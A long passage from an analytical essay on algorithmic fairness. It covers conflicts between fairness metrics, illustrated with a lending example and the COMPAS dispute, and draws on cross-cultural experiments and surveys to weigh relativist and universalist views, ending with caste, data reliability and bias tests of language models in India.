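A lender that never made a mistake would approve 50% of A and 20% of B, so even perfect prediction would violate demographic parity. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, any two of equal score distributions, equal error rates and equal meaning of scores conflict, unless the scores are perfect or useless. They note that American researchers had already found such conflicts between definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

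Allowing small departures from equality is more practical, though how much it helps depends on the data. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only when the base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which allowing small disparities left many models approximately fair by the conflicting measures. The lender's base rates are far apart, so it would have to allow larger disparities. Even if precision were 85% in A and 75% in B, with the true positive rates unchanged, the false positive rates would still be about 14% and 7%.

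The trade-offs between fairness measures do not depend on culture. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they hold "regardless of the specific context" and whether a person or an algorithm assigns the scores. A metaethical relativist can accept that, because moral relativism does not extend to arithmetic. If base rates differ between groups and a tool makes mistakes, an auditor in any country could therefore reject a software firm's promise that the tool will satisfy all the measures exactly. But Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend which measure to give up.

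### What the lender could give up

The present policy gives up equal false positive rates. The lender has other options, and each has a cost:

- **Equal precision and equal false positive rates.** With precision at 80%, the false positive rate in B cannot exceed 6.25%, even if the lender approves everyone there who would repay. To bring A's rate down to B's present 5%, the lender would approve only 125 people in A and turn away 400 of the 500 who would repay.
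- **Equalized odds.** If the lender gave B the same error rates as A, it would approve 320 people from B, and half of them would default.
- **Demographic parity.** If the lender made the same 700 loans but gave 350 to each group, at least 150 borrowers in B would default and at least 150 people in A who would have repaid would get nothing, however well it predicted.

Chouldechova suggests that giving up predictive parity may be best for criminal risk scores in at least some cases. One way is to use a different cut-off for each group. For the lender, that could mean approving someone from B while refusing someone from A who was more likely to repay. It could also leave many borrowers in B with debts they cannot pay.

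Another possibility is to change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who respond to the consequences an institution attaches to its decisions. The institution first equalizes the error rates, then adjusts the consequences for each group until the groups behave alike. Under fairly mild conditions, this satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. For instance, a lender might offer B a larger discount for repaying on time. Members of A could then complain that they get worse terms with the same approval. Penn and Patty do not recommend such a policy, but point out that governments already accept something similar when they scale fines to income.

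### Merit and the cost of mistakes

To apply the identity, the lender must decide what counts as repaying. Suppose it has been counting only people who pay on time. Another 150 applicants in B are farmers who would pay in full after the harvest, a few months late. The lender has already approved 30 of them and recorded them as defaulters. If it counts late payment as repayment, B's base rate rises from 20% to 35%. Precision in B rises to 95%, but the true positive rate falls to 54%, because the lender approved only 190 of the 350 people who would repay. If nobody in A pays late, applicants from B have a strong complaint that they did not have before, even though the lender's decisions have not changed.

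The definition of merit may reflect local norms about debt, but it may also reflect the lender's cash flow. A lender that must repay its own creditors every month has a reason in any culture to care about late payment.

Someone also has to decide which mistakes are worse. If the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at a precision of 80%. Someone wrongly refused a loan may lose the chance to start a business, and someone wrongly approved may lose a house. The low false positive rate in B could therefore be a disadvantage or a protection. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* observes that in criminal justice, a false positive is bad for the offender and a false negative is good. But a false negative can be bad for a future victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as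 a false positive, a wide range even without comparing countries.

People must also choose which groups to compare, because the identity holds however the lender divides its applicants, whether by sex, region or caste. Adding more measures will not remove the need for judgment. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when the data for two groups differ at all, a tool can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some further test. Their theorem treats any difference between the groups as a possible violation, including differences that nobody would call unfair, so people still have to decide which ones matter.

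### Two views of an unequal base rate

In the example, 50% of A and 20% of B would repay. A real lender would have only records and would have to decide how far to trust them. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about, the construct space, from the data that stand in for them, the observed space. An applicant's ability to repay belongs to the construct space, and a credit history to the observed space. Nobody can see the construct space directly, so a designer must make an assumption about it.

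One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data represent people's real qualities accurately enough. The rival view is that measurement misrepresents some groups more than others, which Friedler and colleagues call structural bias. People who hold this view often add that "we're all equal", meaning that the relevant qualities are distributed in about the same way in each group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of arrest records, which will exaggerate a group's reoffending if police arrest its members more often for the same crime. A model that learns from those records will probably discriminate against that group.

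Fairness requires different methods under these worldviews. If the data are accurate, the lender can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly, and forcing equal results across groups would be unfair to some individuals. If the data are distorted and the groups are really equal, equal results avoid discrimination, while treating similar records alike carries the distortion into the lender's decisions.

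Friedler and colleagues allow another reading of "we're all equal". The groups may really differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as bad schools, so a decision-maker should treat them as equal. The two readings are mathematically the same, and Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both, but the difference matters a great deal to borrowers. If B's records are wrong and half of B would repay, the lender can approve 350 people there without causing many defaults, provided it can identify those who would repay. If the records are right, at least 150 of those borrowers will default, and a subsidy or better schools may be needed before more loans to remedy the injustice that lowered B's base rate.

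The two readings also bear differently on relativism. Whether the records are wrong is a factual question, which the lender could investigate by lending to a random sample of the people in B whom it would normally refuse. Whether to hold people responsible for an accurately measured disadvantage is a moral question. Friedler and colleagues illustrate it with a college that might reward achievement at the time of application, look for potential at birth, or try to admit students from different class backgrounds at similar rates. Admissions officers at the same college could easily disagree about which aim to choose. Friedler and colleagues accept that their results may discourage anyone hoping for "a universal notion of fairness", but they ask designers to state their assumptions about the world and the harms they want to prevent. They do not argue that a designer's culture makes those assumptions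 correct.

### Deciding who is similar

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from individuals. Their principle, individual fairness, is that a system should treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about x. D measures how far apart M(x) and M(y) are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If the only possible decisions are to approve or refuse a loan, D can be the difference between their chances of approval.

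Suppose a clerk in A and a market trader in B have the same income and savings, but only the clerk has payslips. If d is 0.05 and the clerk has an 80% chance of approval, the trader's chance must be between 75% and 85%. If the lender considers payslips essential and sets d at 0.6, the trader's chance could be as low as 20%. The inequality is a mathematical version of Hart's constant precept, "Treat like cases alike". The value of d corresponds to his varying criterion.

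Dwork and colleagues say that the similarity metric d should ideally reflect the truth about who is similar. Where nobody knows the truth, they would use the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", and they want the metric to be public and open to revision. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it. A relativist could ask which society has to agree. With a foreign lender, for example, it could be the lender's society or the borrowers'. But Dwork and colleagues don't make a society's agreement the final authority, because they treat what it agrees on as an approximation of the truth, which can be wrong.

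Judging similarity can also require knowledge of a culture. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one group steers its most talented students into science and engineering, while the rest of the population steers its own into finance. An employer who looks for talent by selecting economists from both groups will probably choose the wrong people from the first group, even if it hires at equal rates. The employer has one criterion, talent, but needs to know how to recognize it in each culture. The trader's missing payslips might be a similar case.

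Adjusting d can also build in a view about injustice. Dwork and colleagues describe a form of affirmative action that treats the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group, because unequal access to resources may have kept the disadvantaged group from reaching its potential. Without such an adjustment, individual fairness can permit a hostile lender to show everyone with a low credit score an advertisement designed to drive them away. If most members of a minority have low scores, the lender would lose nearly all its minority customers and keep most of the others, while still treating similar people alike.

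### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years, counting any score above 4 as higher risk. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had higher-risk scores. Among those who were, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low scores. ProPublica saw this as evidence of bias against black defendants.

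Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures roughly support this, since 63% of the black defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again, compared with 59% of the white defendants with such scores. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published by the US federal courts, concluded that ProPublica relied on faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS was racially biased.

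The base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the identity, if COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups as ProPublica found for all defendants together, the false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%. Unequal base rates explain most of the gap, but not all. Chouldechova also found that, after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a wrongful high-risk score were still 1.7 times as high for black defendants.

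Nobody in the dispute could measure actual reoffending, only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, and warns that results based on arrests may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often than from another. Which of the two worldviews someone holds therefore affects how they judge the tool. Someone who trusts the arrest data will think the tool describes an unequal world fairly accurately, while someone who does not may suspect that the base rates are biased.

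Chouldechova's analysis confirmed both the unequal error rates and the approximate predictive parity. Much of the remaining disagreement was about which of the two mattered, and it was among Americans arguing about the same county under the same constitution.

### From needing values to needing local values

The impossibility results support the claim that no tool can satisfy every fairness measure, and they make it plausible that choosing between measures requires values. They provide no evidence that values belong to cultures, a further step a relativist might use to conclude that the right choice is relative to culture. A city that sets a speed limit has to weigh lives against time, which requires values, but it does not follow that the worth of a life varies from city to city.

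A universalist could say that only one of the measures is a real requirement of fairness. The philosophers Brian Hedden and Robert Long, whom *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* cites, deny that unequal false positive rates make an algorithm unfair. The loan example can support their view if we add some assumptions. Suppose the lender knows each person's chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is 80%, which is 500 people in A and 200 in B. The people it refuses have a 20% chance in A and a 5% chance in B. These assumptions reproduce the table on average. The lender has applied the same cut-off to everybody, but the false positive rates are still 20% in A and 5% in B because the groups contain different mixtures of people. Someone from B might reply that these chances depend on the information the lender chose to collect, and that better information would have identified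 more good borrowers in B. That objection is serious, but it concerns accuracy and effort, and it would be equally relevant in any country.

The right measure could also depend on what the tool is for. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked participants to choose between hypothetical algorithms for medical prediction. One was 94% accurate overall but less accurate for women (89%) than for men (99%), while another was 86% accurate for both. Participants gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. They may have noticed that the second algorithm was less accurate than the first for women as well as for men. Applying a universal principle could lead to different measures for cancer and flu, just as it could for loans and bail.

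Relativists can reply to the COMPAS dispute that Americans may belong to several moral communities, and that ProPublica and Northpointe may have spoken for different ones. This is possible, but an auditor would again have to decide which group to consult, this time within one courthouse. Americans may instead share a moral outlook that does not determine which error rates to equalize, in which case an auditor who consulted it would still have to choose a measure.

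Some agreement within a country is possible, at least among non-experts. Srivastava and colleagues also showed people pairs of equally accurate algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory, with 100 participants for each of two scenarios. Demographic parity best matched the answers of 80% of participants when the subject was crime and 73% when it was skin cancer. In the crime scenario, it best matched the answers of 74% of conservatives and 80% of liberals. The participants were younger and more liberal than the American population, so the result may not hold nationally. Even so, Chouldechova had set demographic parity aside as difficult to justify for predicting reoffending, so a localist looking for the American standard would have to decide whether to use the public's answer or the specialists'. People in other countries might prefer other measures, but surveying them would not settle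 whose answer should count there.

If several fairness measures are morally acceptable, a society can still choose among them by law. A legislature might require its lenders to have equal true positive rates and let precision vary, and those lenders would then have a duty to comply. Another legislature might choose differently. Universalists can accept both laws, as they accept different speed limits, provided that both meet whatever fairness requires everywhere.

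## How much judgments of fairness differ between societies

Lawmakers in two countries may choose different fairness measures because their citizens disagree about what is fair. Experiments and surveys can show how much people in different societies disagree, but different answers do not always reflect different principles. People may share a principle but differ in their circumstances or beliefs, like the two managers with and without night buses. They may also share several principles, such as rewarding hard work and keeping pay equal, but weigh them differently.

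The relativist's argument begins with the claim that societies disagree deeply about what is fair. This claim would have the most support if societies held conflicting principles. It would have support only in a weaker form if they shared principles but weighted them differently, and hardly any support if they differed only in their beliefs about the facts.

### Experiments with children and in small societies

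Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. An experimenter offered each pair small food treats, and one child chose whether to accept or reject each offer. If that child rejected it, both got nothing. Some offers gave each child one treat, while others gave the deciding child one and the other child four, or the reverse. Children who rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones were giving up food to avoid inequality.

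In all seven societies studied, children came to reject offers that gave them less than the other child. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but not until about 10 in a Maya community in Mexico. Children rejected offers that gave them more than the other child only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and only when they were older.

Blake and colleagues point out that aversion to getting less than others may have more to do with status than with fairness, although it looks like a good candidate for a universal sense of fairness. When a child turns down one treat to stop a rival from getting four, both get nothing, and earlier work with Western children suggested that the motive was spite. Many of the paired children in Mexico already knew each other, which may have made them less competitive.

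Why children in four societies accepted an advantage is equally unclear. A child who keeps four treats may think the split unfair and want the treats anyway. Blake and colleagues cite experiments in two non-Western populations in which children recognised adult norms against such an advantage, so societies may differ partly in how much weight children give to a norm they know. A child might also accept out of kindness, because rejecting the offer takes away the other child's only treat. The Ugandan result is ambiguous too, because the children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Some children who accept an advantage at 12 may refuse it as adults.

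Western children are not more egalitarian in every task. Blake and colleagues say that children in some non-Western societies share more equally than Western children do, citing among other evidence Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello's *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), a study of merit in three societies.

Adults' behaviour varies as well. Researchers often study it with two bargaining games. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the other person can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study of 15 small-scale societies by Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001). People in all 15 departed substantially from purely selfish behaviour. Their behaviour depended on how much their society traded in markets and how much its members gained by cooperating,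 but participants' individual characteristics did not predict it. According to Blake and colleagues, people in societies with more market trade tend to divide money more equally in both games.

This supports relativism better than the children's game does, because behaviour varied with how each society was organised. But a market trader and someone who rarely deals with strangers may interpret a game with an anonymous partner differently. They could therefore play differently and still agree about how to treat a neighbour or a customer.

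### Luck and merit in 60 countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Those countries contain 80% of the world's population, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026.

Each participant decided whether to change the pay of two real workers who had done a job online. One worker had received $6 and the other nothing. The participant could leave the payments alone, move $1.50 to the unpaid worker, or split the money equally. Some participants learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others that it had gone to the worker who did the job better. A third group learned that a lottery had decided, but that half of any money they moved would be lost.

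The experiment measures accepted inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone splits the money equally, to 1, if everyone leaves the money as it was. In draft slides with the same title as the paper, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) report that telling people the winner had performed better raised accepted inequality by 0.26 on average, while making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.05.

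The researchers also used these choices to estimate how common three views of fairness are in each country. Egalitarians split the money equally whether the winner got it through performance or luck. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both. Each participant saw only one version, so the estimates come from comparing groups. If 80% of a country's participants accepted inequality after good performance and 30% accepted it after a lottery, the country would have 20% egalitarians, 30% libertarians and 50% meritocrats (80 minus 30).

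Countries differed most on whether to redistribute money won by luck. After a lottery, Norwegians redistributed the most and the Chinese the least, and AlphaGalileo reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing money won by chance. Learning that the winner had performed better changed how much people redistributed least in India and China and most in Canada and Australia. Meritocrats were more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per head. Almås and colleagues suggest that scholars' attention to merit may reflect a Western view more than a global one.

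Views of fairness can also differ between two rich Western countries. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found this when they ran a similar experiment in the United States and Norway, although people in both countries gave efficiency about the same importance. Meritocrats were about equally common in both, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway had many more egalitarians.

These results are fairly strong evidence of different principles, because the participants all knew how the winner had got the money and what it would cost to move it. Different beliefs may still explain some of the results. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, said in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people may understand "luck" differently, since in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. A participant who thinks the lottery favoured the right person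 has not accepted chance as a fair basis for pay. Others may have left the money alone because they did not want to interfere between strangers.

A follow-up in China and Norway asked adults whether to redistribute rewards between children who had done a task. Chinese adults accepted almost as much inequality from luck between five-year-olds as between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none between children. This may count against the idea that Chinese participants left lottery winnings alone because they assumed that adults somehow earn their luck, since they might then have accepted less inequality between five-year-olds.

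The disagreement about luck matters for the lender whose records accurately show that fewer people in group B repay, because they went to worse schools. Someone who objects to inequality from luck has a reason to compensate B, and someone who accepts such inequality has less of one. But the experiment involved pairs of individual workers, not groups such as men and women or two castes. Someone who would let a lottery result stand might still object to an employer who paid men more, which the experiment did not test.

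### The same principle with different beliefs

Outside an experiment, people seldom know exactly why one person earns more than another. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that this uncertainty can lead people who share the merit principle to behave quite differently. High earnings are some evidence of good work, and a meritocrat who ignores that evidence will tend to divide money equally, as an egalitarian would. One who forgets how often luck determines earnings will treat high pay as proof of good work and leave the money where it is, as a libertarian would. A researcher who recorded only their decisions would wrongly conclude that they held different principles.

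Almås and colleagues found that people in richer countries were more likely to attribute inequality to background factors, such as luck and family opportunities, and less likely to think that taxing the rich would make them work and invest less. But these beliefs were uncorrelated with the choices people made in the experiment, so a researcher cannot infer someone's principles from their beliefs about the causes of inequality.

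Some of these beliefs are widely shared. NHH's *New paper in PNAS* describes a survey of more than 26,000 people in the same number of countries on whether the rich are richer because they have been more selfish. In most countries, more people strongly agreed than gave any other answer, though the belief varied between and within countries.

Beliefs about why people succeed also affect some people's views on redistribution more than others'. In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) combined experimental games with surveys in the United States and five European countries. Among meritocrats, the belief that merit explains success strongly predicted support for tax and transfer policies. It was a much weaker predictor among egalitarians and libertarians, as one would expect if their principles do not depend on how people became rich. New facts about why people succeed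 might therefore settle a dispute between two meritocrats, but probably not one between an egalitarian and a libertarian.

People who give the same survey answer can hold different views, because they answer with their own country in mind. Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, analysed a 2019 survey of 51,582 people in 34 countries. On average, 81.5% of people in a country agreed that income differences there were too large. The figure was 71.0% in the United States and 65.8% in Norway, although their taxes, benefits and levels of inequality differ greatly. Bechert and Osberg point out that a left-wing American and a right-wing Norwegian might want the same distribution of income and still answer the question differently.

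### Differences within countries

Bechert and Osberg avoided part of this problem by asking about pay. People said what the chairman of a large national company and an unskilled factory worker should each earn, and the researchers divided the first figure by the second. In the average country, the median answer was that the chairman should earn about five times as much. In the United States in 2024, the median chief executive of a listed company received about 372 times the pay of the median manufacturing production worker.

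Only 4.9% of the variation in these answers was between countries, and the other 95.1% was among people in the same country. This makes it harder to speak of a national standard of fair pay, but the measure of variation is sensitive to a few very high answers. The fifth of people in each country who favoured the largest pay gaps accounted for 86.3% of the variation within countries. The survey also concerned pay at the two extremes, so it does not show that countries agree about smaller gaps or about luck.

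A small share of variation can also matter a great deal politically. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another of the same size prefer demographic parity, only 4% of the total variation is between the countries, but a majority vote in each would give opposite results. This doesn't seem to happen with executive pay, at least. Bechert and Osberg found that most people almost everywhere wanted a fairly small ratio, and that countries differed mainly in how large a ratio their less egalitarian minorities would accept.

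Judgments of fairness also differ within a country, including by age and family background. In Norway, according to Almås and colleagues' 2022 review, most children in the fifth grade were egalitarians, but from the seventh grade onwards most were meritocrats. The 15-year-olds from families with little income and education were more often egalitarian than the rest. Experience can also change people's views. In a randomised trial in the United States, more than two years after attending preschool at age three or four, children were more egalitarian than a control group.

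Some groups differ sharply from the rest of their country. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, ran a similar experiment with business students at an Ivy League university. The students chose much more unequal earnings than the average American, whether the inequality came from luck or merit. They also responded far more strongly to the cost of redistribution, apparently because they gave more weight to efficiency. People like them may well go on to run the companies that buy hiring tools, so an auditor who asked American executives what was fair could get a different answer from one who asked the American public.

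### Choosing a fairness measure in four countries

Until recently, researchers had studied whether people consider algorithmic decisions fair in very few countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 such studies. Twenty-three took place in the United States, two each in Britain and the Netherlands, and one each in Germany, South Korea and China. Four covered several countries, and five did not name the country.

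Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. The participants considered three situations:

- **Hiring:** a sales company chooses between male and female applicants.
- **Art prize:** a school gives awards to students, some of whom have artists as parents.
- **Employee award:** a company rewards men and women for high sales.

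For each situation, respondents chose the most appropriate of four measures. One required equal numbers of winners from both groups, whatever the groups' sizes. The others were demographic parity, equalized odds, and equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates. Predictive parity, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, was not an option, so the survey cannot show how people in these countries would have judged that defence.

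The measures are hard for non-experts to understand, and the researchers kept only people who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly. That left 1,533 of the 4,000.

| | China | France | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the comprehension check, out of 1,000 | 512 | 241 | 496 | 284 |
| Measure chosen most often | Equalized odds, but it varied by situation | Equal numbers | Equal opportunity | Equal opportunity |
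| Chose the same measure in all three situations | 37.2% | 34.6% | 40.1% | 30.3% |
| Chose a different measure in each situation | 14.2% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Had at least a bachelor's degree, before exclusions | 69% | 42% | 27% | 30% |

Sasaki and colleagues concluded that country influenced the choice more than any other characteristic they recorded. Men chose demographic parity slightly more often than women did, and equalized odds slightly less often. Within each country, religious and non-religious people gave similar answers, but people of the same religion answered differently in different countries. Japan and the United States were more alike than the pairs the researchers had expected to be similar (China and Japan, France and the United States), which does not fit a simple division between East and West.

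The size of the country effect is uncertain. The Chinese sample had a far higher proportion of graduates than the Chinese population, and the researchers compared one characteristic at a time, so some of the apparent effect of country may be due to education. The French preference for equal numbers is especially doubtful. Three-quarters of the French participants failed the comprehension check, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the others may have picked equal numbers because it was the easiest measure to understand or because it came first in the list. They also suggest that French people may know the idea from policies promoting gender balance in employment.

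The survey gives little sign that the countries hold conflicting principles. Before choosing a favourite, participants rated how suitable each measure was, and on average people in all four countries accepted most of them. The equal-numbers measure drew slightly more disagreement in China, Japan and the United States. People who accept the same measures but rank them differently seem to be weighing shared considerations differently. In Japan, many participants rejected all four measures for the art prize because they thought the school should not consider the students' parents at all. They could be applying the familiar principle that people should not gain or lose from something irrelevant to the award.

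Individual preferences were not very stable either. Between 60% and 70% of participants changed their answer at least once across the three situations. The hiring and employee award questions both involved men, women and sales, yet only about half of participants chose the same measure for both. The answers were not random, though, because 30% to 40% of participants chose the same measure every time, compared with the 6% or so expected if people had picked among four measures by chance. If each situation calls for its own measure, as a localist might say, the auditor would need a local standard for every kind of decision.

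Results from a single country can also differ between surveys. Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity best matched most participants' judgments about crime and skin cancer, whereas Sasaki and colleagues' American participants most often chose equal opportunity. The surveys asked about different situations and used different methods. The first inferred a measure from people's comparisons of algorithms, while the second explained the measures and asked people to choose. An auditor who treated either result as the American view might be reporting an effect of how the researchers asked the question.

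People within a country who disagree about how fair an algorithm is can also agree on which information is fairer for it to use. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans whether a tool that informs bail decisions could fairly use each of eight facts about a defendant, including previous offences, age and race. People on the left generally considered the tool less fair than people on the right did, whichever fact it used. But people across the political spectrum ranked the facts in a consistent order from most to least fair.

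### What fourteen experts meant by fairness

Multiple-choice surveys can miss a meaning of fairness that the researchers did not list. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries for 45 to 60 minutes each. Three were from Bangladesh, two each from Nigeria and New Zealand, and one each from Mexico, Kenya, the United States, Zambia, Ghana, France and Jamaica. They worked in universities, companies and non-profit organisations, and most specialised in AI or in how people use it.

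The experts tended to describe fairness as equity in access and representation, not as equal outcomes. One said, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". A participant from Ghana said that technology companies prefer to work with communities that have smartphones, electricity and fast internet. A Kenyan participant complained about the lack of a chatbot that responds in Swahili and about voices without an African accent. Others wanted local people to have a say in how companies design systems. The usual fairness formulas would not measure any of this if they covered only people already in the data.

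Interviews with so few people can show that a view exists and explain the reasoning behind it, but they cannot show how common it is in Ghana or Kenya, or that it is less common in France, where the researchers interviewed one person. Only some of the 62 suitable experts the researchers identified took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers also asked them to define each value "based on your cultural context", which encourages people to look for cultural differences. The paper credits one remark about "us" in Māori culture to a participant whom its own list places in Bangladesh, so some quotations may be matched to the wrong country. Oguine and colleagues themselves say that the experts do not represent their cultures.

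The experts also did not reject fairness as a value. Much of what they said could follow from different circumstances. Someone in a city with reliable electricity may never think of access as a question of fairness, but might after moving to a village without it. The request for a say in design is harder to classify, because it could come from a principle about who should decide or from a belief that outsiders will get the details wrong. An auditor can act on the complaints about access and language without settling which it is.

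## Which groups and harms a test should look for

A fairness formula compares only the groups that a tester puts into it. Suppose the warehouse company uses its tool in an Indian city, where it shortlists 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, which satisfies demographic parity between the sexes. But 20 of the men and 20 of the women are Dalits, members of the castes at the bottom of India's traditional hierarchy, and the tool shortlists only two Dalit men and two Dalit women. The selection rate is 10% for Dalits and 60% for everyone else, but an auditor who compares only men with women will approve the tool.

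An auditor from a country without castes could easily overlook caste bias. People inherit their caste at birth and traditionally marry within it. Classical accounts rank four groups, from Brahmins (priests and teachers) down to Shudras (labourers), and place Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", outside and below all four. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 17% of Indians are Dalits and cites evidence of caste bias in job applications, wages and farm loans.

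### Caste, religion and unreliable records in India

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with 10 to 30 years' experience of marginalised communities or social justice work. They argue that fairness researchers mostly study race and gender because those dominate American public debate. For India, they add caste, religion, disability, class, ethnicity, gender identity and sexual orientation.

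An auditor who adds caste to a test usually has to infer it, because the data seldom record it directly. Names, occupations, neighbourhoods and spending on beef or pork can reveal a person's caste or religion. The meaning of these proxies varies within India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that in a village its owner is the richest person around. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports 93.3% accuracy in identifying Scheduled Castes, the legal category that covers most Dalits, from names in Bihar, where many people have a caste surname. Names in Rajasthan seem to indicate caste less consistently.

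Removing surnames may not do much to stop a model from learning people's caste. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the model will then learn it from postcodes. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, so this probably depends on the city. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also reports that no system in use in India has performance figures broken down by caste. Auditors could produce these figures by collecting people's castes, but someone might later misuse the list.

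The other records are often unreliable too. At the time of the interviews, about half of Indians had no internet access, and most of the people without it were women, rural people and Adivasis (indigenous peoples). Women often borrowed phones, so a phone's history might describe several people. Male heads of household answered surveys on women's behalf, and data workers recorded the answers as the women's own. Some women expected a lending app to score them badly, so they took out loans in the names of male relatives and repaid them. A lender's records would credit those repayments to men and make women's base rate of repayment look lower than it was. An auditor who computed equalized odds from such records would attribute some people's data to others.

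Nearly all the interviewees mentioned reservations, the quotas that India's constitution permits for groups with a history of subordination. Governments designed them for Dalits and Adivasis and later extended them to others. A quota can conflict with the usual fairness formulas. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 college places, 15 of them reserved for a group with only 50 applicants. If the group's applicants get only those places, 30% of them are admitted, compared with about 9% of everyone else. The college has met its quota but violated demographic parity. Demographic parity compares admission rates only among this year's applicants, whereas the quota is meant to repair an exclusion that may explain why so few people from the group applied.

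Sambasivan and colleagues warn that making a model's outputs fair by local standards can be "window dressing" when the people it affects have no power over it. One of their examples is a face recognition service for police in eight Indian states, whose makers retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. Another is a tracking device with a camera, a microphone and GPS that some cities gave to Dalit sanitation workers. Some women avoided using the toilet while wearing it. Their complaint was about being watched at all, so equal accuracy across castes would not have resolved it. These cases show that an auditor can choose the right groups and still measure the wrong harm. The interviews cannot establish how common such cases are, and the interviewees were people likely to have seen the worst ones.

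### What caste tests have found

Researchers have tested many language models for caste bias since 2025, and the results depend heavily on the task. Tests of stereotypes usually find a lot of bias. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan et al., 2025) found higher bias scores when comparing Dalits and Shudras with dominant castes.

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) rewrote BBQ's stories to hint at a person's group rather than name it. For example, a story might mention the sacred thread that Brahmin men wear. In one example, a Llama model declined to answer when the story described a person as Muslim or used the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about "a person who prays five times a day". Across eight open-weight models, the average bias score on the short stories was 0.05 with explicit labels and 0.31 with hints. For caste, the score with hints was 0.60. Showing the models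 five worked examples lowered the overall average to 0.06, but the caste score only to 0.23.

The comparison between categories is less well supported than the finding about hints. Only ten annotators in India, from a pool of 16, checked the caste hints, and the caste stories came from a different benchmark (BharatBBQ) than the other stories. Vedula and colleagues also report that gender had the lowest scores, but that ranking is doubtful because three of the eight models scored above 0.3 on gender, while the average for religion was 0.11.

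Tests for caste bias in language models' decisions have given mixed results. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, ran five studies covering all of India's districts and found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. But Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias when they varied surnames associated with legally protected castes. They cite another study that changed names in Indian interview transcripts and also detected no significant effect.

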